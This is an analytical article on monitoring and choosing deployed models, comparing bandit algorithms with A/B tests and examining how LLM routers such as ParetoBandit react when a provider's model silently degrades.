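Newer judges aren't reliably better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept the judging prompt fixed while testing successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and found no consistent improvement. Yang and colleagues tested 18 changes of judge, each to the next size or release, and only two brought a statistically reliable gain, both from the same increase in size. A team that changes judges halfway through a comparison therefore changes how results are scored, without necessarily making the scores more accurate.

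A team that has stored a model's answers can measure the effect of swapping the judge. Suppose a model scored 88% on a fixed set of requests in March, and the same model name scores 75% on them in June. If the June judge gives the March answers 80%, then eight points of the drop come from the judge and five, by the June judge's marks, come from the model. The team needs the March answers to separate the two effects, but it can do so even if the provider has withdrawn the old judge, because it still has that judge's marks.

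Yitao Li's method of re-scoring human-marked answers, or anchors, does this continuously. It turns changes in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones into bets like those behind a confidence sequence. If the anchors raise an alarm before the live scores do, or within a set period afterwards, the method attributes the alarm to the judge. It then leaves open whether the model changed too, because the live scores are no longer trustworthy. The method also has to track topics separately. In one experiment, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them.

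Anchors show only whether the judge still scores old answers as it used to. As Jiapeng Li points out, they can't reveal that the same judge makes new mistakes on a new model's answers. To find those mistakes, people have to mark fresh answers from every model in the comparison. The judge saves little of this work. With 80 human-marked tasks, adding its scores narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

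*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system that makes such checks every week. People mark about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles, and the team compares the judge with individual human raters. A detected decline leads to a revised scoring guide, which a person has to approve. The team keeps the old guide in case it needs to revert. If agreement is around 90%, 300 marks can reliably reveal a week-to-week change of about five percentage points or more, but not a much smaller one.

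### What the log has to record

Most of the corrections above are impossible to make afterwards if the team didn't save the right information at the time. For each request, an auditor would need:

- the time, the request and any context that the rule used;
- which models were available, and the propensity of every one of them;
- the exact version of the chosen model, with its system prompt and settings;
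- the full answer, and any shadow answers;
- the raw score and any separate record of severity, as well as the pass or fail;
- the version and prompt of the judge, or the identity of the human marker;
- when the result arrived, or the reason it is missing;
- whether the answer was in a random sample for human marking, and with what probability.

The log should also include the rule's settings, every restart or discarded record, and the reasons for ending a test or replacing a model. Deleting old results from the rule's working memory is often sensible, but if they are also deleted from the log, no one can check whether the restart was justified. If a provider doesn't disclose version numbers, the team can at least save the date and the model's answers to a fixed set of requests.

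Propensities need care under Thompson sampling because the method doesn't require calculating them. The team can estimate them by repeating the random draw many times before each assignment. With only 100 repetitions, a model with a 1% chance of selection gets an estimate of zero 37% of the time, which makes later analysis that divides by the propensity impossible. With 10,000, the estimate is usually within about a fifth of the true value. It is safer to calculate the probabilities first, raise any that are below a chosen minimum, and then use the same probabilities to assign the request and to fill in the log.

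## Do bandits choose deployed models better than A/B tests?

Better records make a bandit easier to audit, but most teams would adopt one because they expect users to get fewer wrong answers than with A/B tests. Whether that happens depends on what the team does after the A/B test. In some published comparisons, the test never ends and the weaker model keeps half the traffic. In practice, a team usually stops the test after a set number of requests and deploys the winner.

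This example again uses models A and B, which start out right 90% and 85% of the time, and covers 100,000 requests. Either both accuracies stay constant, or A's drops to 70% halfway through. The table gives the approximate number of errors beyond those of a team that always used the better model.

| Method | No change | A drops to 70% halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split throughout | 2,500 | 5,000 |
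| Equal split for 2,000 requests, then the winner | 50 | 7,550 |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and overall averages | 250 | 2,750 |
| Equal split for 2,000 requests, then the winner, with a new test after an alarm | 50 | 210 |

The last row assumes that both success rates are known and that the model in use has a CUSUM alarm with a threshold of $\ln 100{,}000$. A false alarm would add about 50 errors.

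The bandit does much better than the endless split, but worse than the short test as long as nothing changes. After a change, the short test is the worst of the four because nobody repeats it. Repeating it when the deployed model's results get worse is the simplest remedy, and it needs no bandit. But this fails if B improves instead, because B is receiving no requests. Epsilon-greedy would hardly do better. If B rose to 95% halfway through, B's old results would keep its average below A's for nearly all of the remaining 50,000 requests.

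### Six rules on two datasets

The most direct comparison on machine-learning models is *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, by McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025) of Aimpoint Digital Labs. They used two datasets, one of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and one of bank-account records, of which 1.1% are fraudulent. They split each dataset into eight successive chunks and, at the end of each chunk, trained a new model on all the data so far. Within each chunk, the data arrived in batches, and they compared six rules for choosing which model to use. The scores cover only the last six chunks, because there was no choice of model before then.

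Balanced accuracy, the measure for the census data, averages a model's success rates on high and low earners, so guessing scores 0.5. PR-AUC, the measure for the fraud data, summarises how well a model finds frauds without flagging honest customers, and guessing would score about 0.011.

| Rule | Census (balanced accuracy) | Fraud (PR-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 0.6571 | 0.0545 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.6417 | 0.0690 |
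| UCB | 0.6398 | 0.0529 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.6117 | 0.0548 |
| Newest model if its validation score is better | 0.5995 | 0.0649 |
| Always the newest model | 0.5915 | 0.0523 |

In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, the A/B test beat every bandit on the census data. This contradicts their conclusions that bandits match or exceed standard practice and that epsilon-greedy matched or beat the top method on both datasets. On the fraud data, two of the three bandits did worse than the validation rule. Epsilon-greedy was still the only rule to finish in the top two on both datasets.

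The paper's "A/B test" is actually a shadow run. It scores the current model and the newest one on the same sample of new cases, and deploys the newest if the relative improvement exceeds a threshold. It doesn't split requests at random, and the printed procedure contains no significance test, although the paper credits significance testing for the census result. Scoring both models on the same cases gives the test a considerable advantage over a bandit, and may explain much of its lead.

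The A/B test could also compare only the current model with the newest, while the bandits could return to any model trained so far. This probably mattered a great deal on the fraud data, where McClendon and colleagues deliberately overfit the models so that only the early ones worked well on new cases. Epsilon-greedy mostly used the second model trained, which was the best. The validation rule kept using the first, and the A/B test moved on to later models and couldn't go back. A shadow run of all the models would, like the bandits, have allowed a return to any earlier model.

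The census scores are also consistent with the A/B test having replaced a good older model. It led epsilon-greedy by two to seven points in each of the first four scored chunks, then trailed by about three points in the last two.

The exploration settings differed between the datasets as well. Epsilon was 0.1 for the census data and 0.3 for the fraud data. UCB used an exploration constant of 0.1 and batches of 300 cases for the census data, and a constant of 1 and batches of 10,000 for the fraud data. Epsilon-greedy used batches of 700 on the fraud data, so it chose a model about fourteen times as often as UCB did. UCB's poor result there may therefore be due more to its settings than to its selection rule.

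Neither dataset had a known change point, and none of the bandits discounted old results or tested for change. The experiment is mainly about choosing among fixed models of different quality and is weak evidence about drift.

### A reward for improving

The reward is the weakest part of the design. The bandits didn't receive a model's score as their reward. They received 1 if the score on a batch was higher than the score on the batch before, and 0 otherwise. Here is how three models might fare:

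| Model | Scores on five batches | Rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and steady | 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Poor and steady | 0.60, 0.61, 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Worse but improving | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

A bandit with these rewards can't distinguish the good model from the poor one, and it chooses the improving model more often, though that model is the worst of the three. Random variation has roughly the same effect, because when a model's quality is steady, good or poor, each batch is as likely to score above the previous one as below it.

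This happens if the reward compares a model's score with its score on its own previous batch, as one formula in the paper does. Another formula uses the previous batch's score, whichever model handled it. The good model then gets a reward of 1 when it takes over from the poor one, and the poor model gets 0 when it takes over from the good one, so a bandit can learn something each time it switches. The reward still averages about 0.5 while the bandit stays with either model, and a mediocre model can get 1 by following a bad one.

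Successive batches also contain different cases, and a batch of 700 bank accounts includes about eight frauds, so its PR-AUC would vary largely by chance under either formula. Epsilon-greedy may have settled on the best fraud model by luck. McClendon and colleagues give one score per rule and don't report how much it would vary between runs.

The flaw is easy to fix by using the batch score itself as the reward. A better reward would be the difference between the chosen model's score and a fixed reference model's score on the same batch, which also removes most of the effect of unusually hard batches.

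### Bandits on live traffic

The idea of replacing A/B tests with an automatic rule predates this experiment. *Online Learning for Non-Stationary A/B Tests* (2018) proposed a learning rule for choosing among released versions of a system, partly because engineers had to check A/B tests by hand every day or week. *Online and Scalable Model Selection with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xie, Tashman and colleagues, 2021) described Automatic Model Selector, a bandit from the advertising company Xaxis that chose among machine-learning models on live traffic. The models predict how likely a user is to click on an advertisement, and Xaxis uses the predictions to set its bids in automated auctions for advertising space.

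The system works on two timescales:

1. Once a day, it retrains every candidate model and recalculates each one's performance on live traffic, such as clicks per advertisement shown.
2. Every 15 minutes, epsilon-greedy chooses the model that will set the bids until the next choice.
3. The exploration rate declines in a straight line, $\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 \max(0,\, 1 - t/\alpha)$, and reaches zero at time $\alpha$.

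Xie and colleagues kept the turns short so that the models would face similar market conditions. But with two models and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the trailing model gets only about five of the day's 96 turns, so its daily result depends heavily on when those turns occur.

The two reported live tests each compared two models. In the first, a model trained on the last 60 days of data generally did better than one trained on the last seven days, although the seven-day model had the better offline score for about the first week. In the second, a model with about 1,000 features had only a slight lead offline over one with about 7,000, but clearly beat it on live traffic. In both tests, the system gradually moved traffic to the better model.

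The system worked as designed, but Xie and colleagues didn't run an A/B test alongside it, so they couldn't measure how much it gained over one. They cite a 2019 study of airline pricing in which Thompson sampling among pricing models brought in more revenue than choosing a model at random.

The system also handles drift poorly. Xie and colleagues describe advertising markets as volatile, yet their system permanently stops exploring at time $\alpha$. The live click rate in the training-data test also covered 30 days, so it combined results from up to 30 daily versions of the same model. Xie and colleagues left changing rewards and delayed results to future work.

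Later industry work is more cautious. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly from Amazon, describes the problems of using adaptive experiments naively where conditions keep changing. To address them, it presents a framework for counterfactual inference, which estimates how an option would have performed with users who got a different one.

### Two options that change places

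In *Adaptively Optimize Content Recommendation Using Multi Armed Bandit Algorithms in E-commerce* (2021), Xiang, West and colleagues at the retailer Home Depot simulated a test in which the better option changed partway through. The options were two versions of a shop's content rather than models. Version 2 turned more visitors into buyers than version 1 at first and fewer later, and the two did equally well over the whole test.

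Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and UCB1 all ended with more purchases than an A/B test that split traffic evenly between two versions throughout. Thompson sampling sent about 98% of traffic to the version it estimated to be better and had the most purchases in the first half of the run. Epsilon-greedy, which explored on 20% of visits, settled at about 90%. UCB1 shifted traffic more slowly but had the most purchases by the end.

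Xiang and colleagues published the totals only as curves, but Thompson sampling probably beat the equal split only slightly, because it kept most of its traffic on version 2 after the conversion rates reversed. If version 2 converts 12% of visitors in the first half and 8% in the second, and version 1 does the opposite, a rule that gives version 2 98% of the traffic throughout converts 11.92% and then 8.08%. That averages 10%, the same as an equal split. UCB1 probably did better because it still had enough traffic on version 1 to respond to the change.

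The team also ran about 1,000 offline trials on records of the shop's past A/B tests. The method replays the log and keeps only the visits where the bandit chooses the version the visitor saw. Thompson sampling had the highest average reward, and epsilon-greedy also beat the equal split. UCB1 did worst across all tests, but it too beat the equal split when the success rates differed by at least 0.2 percentage points. The equal split in these comparisons never ends, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

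Finally, the team tested a bandit live on the shop's app, where it chose among five ways of ordering the content on the home page. Compared with the default order, it raised the click rate by 6.13% and the conversion rate by 16.1%, both in relative terms. It also beat an outside supplier's bandit, by 2.9% and 1.4%. Some or all of the gain over the default may have come from finding a better order, which an ordinary A/B test of the five might also have found.

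### Harder tests

Bandits have performed less well on benchmarks built from other companies' experiments. In *AExGym* (2024), which uses the ASOS data among others, ordinary Thompson sampling did far worse than an equal split, and versions that accounted for time still did slightly worse. On data from a field experiment at several sites, a version that used context did 0.5% better than an equal split, while ordinary Thompson sampling did 1.8% worse.

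These results differ from those of the Home Depot trials partly because the researchers measured success differently. Xiang and colleagues counted reward during the test, so a bandit gained by using the likely winner early. Che and colleagues, in their ASOS tests, judged only the final choice, so early gains did not count and a misleading first batch could still make that choice worse.

In Kim's simulations, ordinary Thompson sampling still ended on the best option when the common level jumped by up to twice the gap between options, but it failed when the jumps were six times the gap.

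Few tests on data with real drift include an A/B test. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) compares only bandits, using forest records sorted by elevation so that the patterns in the data shift. Over 20,000 steps, a rule that restarted after a CUSUM alarm had a dynamic regret of 542, compared with 1,564 for the same rule without restarts, 753 for sliding-window UCB and 2,217 for discounted UCB. The alarm caught at most 23% of the changes on the real streams, so a few well-placed restarts were enough to reduce regret. The seven arms match the seven forest types in the data, which suggests that the rules were choosing which forest type to predict rather than which model to use. In the advertising benchmark that Gerogiannis and colleagues used, the traffic was real but the researchers inserted the change points themselves.

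The most useful recent evidence on deployed models involves no bandit at all. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested ways of responding to drift on 13 streams, eight of them real. Two of their policies retrained the model whenever a detector signalled a change. One deployed the new model immediately, while the other gave it a live trial:

1. Send 20% of requests to the new model until the right answers to 300 of them are known.
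2. Unless it is clearly worse than the old model, send it all requests until 600 more answers are known, and run the old model in the background.
3. Keep the new model if it beats the old one by a modest statistical margin. Otherwise, go back.

The trial lowered the net score on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. The net score is the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining and reverting. One retraining carries the same penalty as one error. On the forest records, the trial led to 57 reversals per run and lowered the score by 4.6%.

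Much of this is due to delay, because the correct answers arrived 800 requests late and a full trial therefore took about 3,700 requests. Suppose drift has made the new model 15 points better than the old one. During a trial, the old model still answers 80% of the first 2,300 requests, which adds about 276 errors. If the new model is instead 15 points worse, the trial adds only about 69 errors, whereas immediate deployment adds 15 per hundred requests until somebody replaces the model. A trial therefore helps when retraining often produces bad models and does harm when drift has made the old model bad. When retraining was counted as equal to 200 errors, the policy with the trial had the best average rank, but the differences between policies were no longer statistically significant.

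Such results also depend on how good the candidates are. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) finds that the ranking of update policies in network intrusion detection changes with the amount of data used to train the new model. Training it on 2,000 cases instead of 512 raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. When the old and new models had equal amounts of data, checking the new one before deployment gave no clear gain on average.

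### An experiment that would decide the question

The evidence favours bandits when the alternative is a long equal split and the models differ enough for the gap to show quickly. It favours a short A/B test followed by deployment when changes are rare, or when the final choice matters more than the reward earned during the test. If every model's predictions can eventually be checked against the right answers, a shadow run is better than either. The census result is the only clear win for A/B tests over bandits on machine-learning models, but it actually supports shadow runs.

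No study here gives both methods a fair chance on the same models with known changes. The streams that Sadeghian and colleagues used would allow it. One of them, a long series of sensor readings of insects, has documented change points at least 25,497 cases apart. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Train a pool of models on the start of the stream, score every model on every later case, and store the results.
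2. Replay the stream with an A/B test that ends in deployment, once with repeats on a schedule and once with repeats after an alarm.
3. Replay it with Thompson sampling, using the full record, a sliding window, and restarts after the same alarm.
4. Choose the settings of every method on other streams, and give all of them the same models to choose from.
5. Count the correct answers over the whole stream, including those given during tests.
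6. Repeat everything on a shuffled copy of the stream, which has no drift, to measure what each method loses in quiet times.

Because the results are stored, each replay takes little compute, but thousands of replays of one stream can't replace tests on more streams. This stream has 355,275 cases, enough for at most 14 changes that far apart. Replaying it shows how much a rule's results vary by chance but adds no new kinds of drift, a limit that Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge in their own repeated runs.

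If the A/B test with an alarm matched the best bandit, a team with two or three models would have little reason to run a bandit. A bandit should do relatively better with more models, because an equal split among ten models sends nine-tenths of the traffic to models that aren't the best.

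## Do bandit routers notice when a language model gets worse?

A router is the part of a service that decides which language model answers each prompt. It is meant to save money by sending easy prompts to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Many routers learn how to divide prompts once, from stored examples. A bandit router keeps learning while it is in use, so it might detect when a provider's unannounced change makes a model worse.

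In the most detailed simulation so far, a bandit router moved some traffic away from a model that got worse but was slow to move it back when the model recovered.

### How often models change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 study of ChatGPT's changing behaviour compared two versions of each model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, instead monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, every hour for more than four months. Their test is cheap because the prompt is a single letter:

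1. Send the letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of one) in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this in two periods, and average each token's log probability within each period.
3. Compute $S$, the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times. If the shuffled data rarely give a difference as large as $S$, the endpoint has probably changed.

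The test detected 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. At Fireworks, one of the ten providers, the rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. But the test can detect a single extra training step, and new chips or software can also trigger it. Many of these changes may therefore have had no effect on quality.

Incident reports are better evidence that quality sometimes falls. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic worsened the answers of its Claude models. According to InfoQ (2025), the decline looked like normal variation at first, and in the worst hour one bug misrouted 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. As late as 12 September, Anthropic added an affected model to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on the social network X ran with an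 altered system prompt.

The next case was harder to detect, even for the provider. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a decline in Anthropic's coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and also added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times. The company's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and finding the bug took over a week.

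A broader set of tests eventually showed that the new instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. If a model falls from 90% to 87%, a CUSUM test with a threshold of $\ln 1000$ needs about 1,500 results to detect the change, even if both rates are known in advance. A router would therefore have difficulty detecting a decline of that size. The changes didn't affect the programming interface, so they would have worsened the results of a router that chose among coding agents, but not of one that called the models directly.

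### How ParetoBandit works

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) presents a router built for these conditions and tests it with three models. The scores are averages of ratings from 0 to 1 given by a language model judge.

| Model | Cost per request | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.00003 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Large | $0.0005 | 0.923 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

Gemini costs 28 times as much as Mistral and scores less than one point higher on average, but it does better on some prompts. The router has to find those prompts and stay within a budget.

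ParetoBandit turns each prompt into a list of 26 numbers, $x$. A small language model encodes the text, a standard statistical method reduces the result to 25 numbers, and the last is always 1. For each model $k$, the router then predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, $\hat\theta_k^\top x$. It handles each request as follows:

1. Compute every model's score,

$$\hat\theta_k^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{v_k} - (\lambda_c + \lambda_t)\,\tilde c_k,$$

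and use the model with the highest.

2. When the reward $r$ arrives, discount the chosen model's record by $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of requests since its last update, and add the new result:

$$A_k \leftarrow \gamma^d A_k + x x^\top, \qquad b_k \leftarrow \gamma^d b_k + r x, \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k.$$

3. Update the price on spending, $\lambda_t$.

The second term of the score is a confidence bonus like UCB's, except that it depends on the prompt. It is large when the model has answered few similar prompts for the router. The third term penalizes cost, where $\tilde c_k$ is the model's price on a logarithmic scale and $\lambda_c$ is a fixed weight that sets how strongly the score favors cheap models.

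With $\gamma = 0.997$, a result's weight falls to half after 231 requests and to 37% after about 333. The router also increases the exploration bonus of unused models by dividing the variance $v_k$ by $\gamma^d$. The bonus grows slowly, to about 2.5 times its original size after 600 requests without use, and reaches its cap of about 14 times after some 1,760.

The price on spending depends on $\bar c_t$, a running average of recent costs, and on the operator's budget per request, $B$:

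$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.05\left(\frac{\bar c_t}{B} - 1\right),$$

with $\lambda_t$ held between 0 and 5. Overspending raises the price, and underspending lowers it. Whenever $\lambda_t$ is above zero, the router also excludes models that cost more than $1/(1+\lambda_t)$ times the price of the most expensive one. Even slight overspending therefore makes Gemini unavailable until the price falls back to zero.

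### The test with a degraded model

Taberner-Miller had all three models answer prompts from nine public benchmarks and stored the judge's scores. The main test used 1,824 requests in three phases of 608 and was repeated 20 times. In the second phase, Mistral's score dropped to 0.75, about 18% below normal, while its price stayed the same. The third phase reused the prompts from the first, and Mistral's quality returned to normal.

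At the moderate budget of $0.00066 per request, Mistral's share of traffic fell from 71% to 50%, then recovered only to 54%. The average reward was 0.885 in the first phase and 0.863 in the last.

The router responded only partially to the drop. In the second phase, it still sent Mistral half the requests, although Mistral scored lower on average than Llama and cost 18 times as much. Mistral may have remained the better choice for prompts that Llama handles badly, but the router's memory of earlier results probably contributed too. The router started with a record for each model equivalent to 1,164 results, drawn from a separate set of prompts. Given that start and the reported shares of requests, bad results would make up about 69% of Mistral's weighted record by the end of the second phase. Its estimated average would be about 0.80, still slightly above Llama's.

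The same arithmetic explains the slow recovery. Halfway through the last phase, bad results would still make up about 30% of the record and hold the estimate five points too low, and at the end it would be two points too low. This calculation ignores differences between prompts, but an error of that size would be enough to send many close decisions to Llama. The router also gets fewer new results from Mistral while Mistral's share is low. The extra exploration helps little, because Mistral never went unused for long and, as Taberner-Miller notes, the cost penalty can outweigh the exploration bonus.

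Without a budget, the router kept its quality up by spending 24.2% more in the second phase than in the first. The average reward was 0.925 in the first phase and 0.926 in the second. Gemini's share of requests rose by about 17 percentage points, and each request that moves from Mistral to Gemini costs nearly one and a half cents more. The router couldn't do this at the moderate budget, which would cover Gemini on only about 4% of requests even if Llama answered all the others.

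ParetoBandit doesn't alert operators when a model gets worse, so they would learn of it from changes in the traffic shares or the bill. Either could also change because users had started sending different prompts. A change detector on each model's scores would make the cause easier to find.

Price changes are easier to handle, because the router receives the cost of every request. In another test, Gemini became almost free for 608 requests. ParetoBandit sent it more traffic, which raised the average reward by up to 0.071, and returned to within 4% of its budget once the old price was back. It was able to do so because it penalizes spending. A version that only discounted old results spent up to 5.5 times its budget after the price went back up. Discounting raises the confidence bonus of an expensive, little-used model, which can lead the router to choose it.

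### How large a drop the router can recover from

In an appendix, Taberner-Miller repeated the degradation test with Mistral's score cut to values between 0.85 and 0.05. Recovery counted as full if the average reward in the last phase was at least 97% of the first-phase average.

The router recovered fully within 608 requests when Mistral's score dropped to as low as about 0.74, which is about 17% below the whole system's normal average of 0.89. The main test used a score of 0.75, just inside this limit. Within 1,216 requests, the router recovered fully from drops of up to about 30%, or a score of 0.62. After the most severe drops, the reward returned to about 90% of normal within 608 requests and 93% within 1,216.

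These percentages overstate the recovery. If Llama answered every request, the average score would be 0.793, which is 90% of the normal 0.885. A result of 90% after a severe drop may therefore mean that the router had hardly gone back to Mistral. Reaching 97% means regaining only about 71% of what the usual mixture of models adds to Llama alone. The main test reached 97.5%, with a confidence interval from 96.7% to 98.2%, so full recovery is uncertain even on this measure.

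The longer runs were still improving when they ended, which suggests that the router would eventually recover from larger drops too. But if a provider fixes a fault within a day, a service with only a few hundred requests a day could keep avoiding the repaired model for several days.

### What the simulation leaves out

The test closely resembled the one used to tune the router. Taberner-Miller chose the discount and the amount of exploration using different prompts, but the same model failed in simulation for nearly as long. The router would have used no discount if it had been tuned only for steady conditions. With the chosen settings, it also coped with failures of Llama and Gemini, and discounting reduced performance by less than 0.1% when nothing changed. However, each failure was sudden and affected only one model. The tests did not cover a slow decline or one that affected only coding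 prompts.

The 17-point drop in the average score was also far larger than the 3% drop that Anthropic measured for its system-prompt change. A bug that lowers scores by 20 points on 16% of requests would reduce the average by only about three points.

All the scores came from a stored table, so asking for the same answer twice gave the same reward. The judge was DeepSeek-R1. Two other judges ranked the three models in the same order, but DeepSeek-R1's scores had the largest gaps between models, which makes routing look most useful. The budget doesn't include the cost of judging, which could easily exceed the fraction of a cent that an answer from Llama or Mistral costs.

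Feedback was also immediate and complete, which probably matters most. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets half the traffic. With a discount of 0.997, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if every answer is graded. If only 2% are graded, the effective sample shrinks to about seven answers and the standard error rises to almost 12 points. The router also has to estimate 26 coefficients for each model, which is too many for seven results. Discounting old results more slowly would help, but the router would then take longer to react.

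Late rewards are another problem. ParetoBandit stores each prompt's 26 numbers so that it can use a reward that arrives hours later, but its published update rule gives that reward full weight regardless of its age. After a model is updated, rewards for the old version's answers could keep arriving and count as fresh evidence. Weighting each reward by the time of the request would fix this.

Taberner-Miller lists the offline evaluation as the first limitation and a live deployment as the most immediate next step.

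A team can supplement rewards with the one-letter test, which costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices with hourly checks. If the test raises an alarm, the team could run a fixed set of test questions on the changed model and restart its record if the scores have moved. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the log probabilities this test needs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the text of the replies, costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and has run on 131 endpoints. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. If one request in six hits a faulty server, a single check will usually miss the fault, but ten independent checks have about an 83% chance of including at least one bad reply.

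### Other routers that learn in use

When Taberner-Miller published the ParetoBandit paper, she knew of no other language-model router that discounted old results or had been systematically tested under changes in quality or price. DR-SPARSE, which learns from random audits, has since undergone a synthetic test with two updates. Lee and Wong propose testing routers under natural and controlled drift. Three other recent routers learn from feedback, but none of their published tests or guarantees shows how they would respond when a model gets worse.

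In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of linear model with a confidence bonus to choose among ten language models, describing each prompt with 424 numbers. Their router can keep learning after launch, which they say can help it adapt to drift. But they froze the version they submitted to the public benchmark RouterArena, where it ranked second in May 2026. It got 75.5% of answers right for $1.00 per thousand prompts, while always using the model listed as DeepSeek-chat got 70.3% right for $0.10.

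That benchmark result depends on a snapshot of the models. If "DeepSeek-chat" is a general name and the model behind it kept changing, the frozen router would keep treating each new release like the one it had learned about. Turning on continued learning would help only slowly, because the published update rule never discounts old results.

Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, replace the linear model with a neural network, which can learn more complex relations between prompts and rewards. They replayed 36,497 stored prompts in 20 slices, routing each prompt to one of 11 models. Their router earned an average reward of about 0.6, compared with just over 0.5 for always using the cheapest model, and cost about a third as much as always using the best one. They didn't simulate any drift. The network retrains only after each slice, on all the results so far.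 A slice holds about 1,825 prompts, as many as ParetoBandit's whole degradation test, so a sudden decline could begin and end before the network had learned from it.

Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, deal with another kind of change, the arrival of new models. An organisation can often keep only a few models in service at once, so trying a new one may mean dropping one that works. Their method, StageRoute, operates on two timescales:

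1. At each of $K$ scheduled update points, choose up to $M$ models to keep in service, using optimistic estimates of their quality and cost.
2. Until the next update point, calculate what share of requests each of these models should get within the limits on spending and traffic, and assign each request at random in those proportions.

For $N$ new models over $T$ requests, Li and Li bound the regret, apart from logarithmic factors, by terms of order

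$$\sqrt{MKT} + \frac{NT}{MK}.$$

The first term is the regret from learning about the models in service. The second is the regret from waiting before a good new model is deployed. More frequent updates shorten the wait but leave less time to learn about each selection. The terms balance when $MK$ is about $N^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, and the regret is then of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 20 new models, four places and a million requests, this gives about 180 update points if we ignore constants.

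StageRoute assumes that each model's average quality stays the same. It would treat a release under a new name as a new model with an empty record, which is sensible. A model updated silently under its old name would keep its old record. If the team can detect the update from outside, it could register the changed model as a new one.

### Routers in use, and reasons for giving them up

Some companies offer customers automatic routing, though not necessarily with a bandit. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a public beta that uses a classifier to rate each prompt on its complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. A classifier of this kind rates only the prompt, so nobody would notice a change in one of the models without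 measuring the models separately.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing prompts to reasoning models for ChatGPT users on free and low-price plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way to save money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* infers that users disliked waiting longer for answers.

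*Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* (Perez, 2026) gives a fuller account of a router that failed. Perez's company, Manifest, launched it in March 2026 to sort prompts into four levels of difficulty. About 7,000 users tried it over four months, with mixed results. The prompt often didn't show how hard the task was. For example, a request to improve a project's tests could concern a personal website or the Linux kernel. Switching models mid-session made the work less consistent, and the unpredictability made the surrounding software harder to test and maintain.

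Perez also found that caching saved more money than routing. Providers charge 75% to 90% less for text that a model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Another model with an empty cache would have to be four to ten times cheaper to match that price for the same text.

Some of Perez's objections apply even more strongly to a bandit, because exploration adds more switches between models, although Manifest's router wasn't a bandit and Perez doesn't discuss models getting worse. In Bao and colleagues' tests, rewording a prompt changed the chosen model 16.7% of the time. A rule that favoured the generally better model in close cases cut this to 2.4% but slightly lowered the benchmark score.

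The obvious remedy is to choose one model for each session. This preserves the cache and consistency, but it gives the bandit far fewer separate trials. If a session has 20 requests, ParetoBandit's memory of about 333 requests covers about 17 sessions, divided among all the models. The bandit would need a longer memory to detect a decline, which would make it respond more slowly.

Choosing a model per session would at least allow a better reward. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Eisele (2026), a developer who wants to see and influence the router's choices, proposes comparing models by the cost of reaching a change he can accept. A cheap model can lose its savings if it needs repeated explanations and corrections, which also take up the developer's time. A bandit could include that added cost by scoring the finished session, but might miss it if it scored each answer separately.
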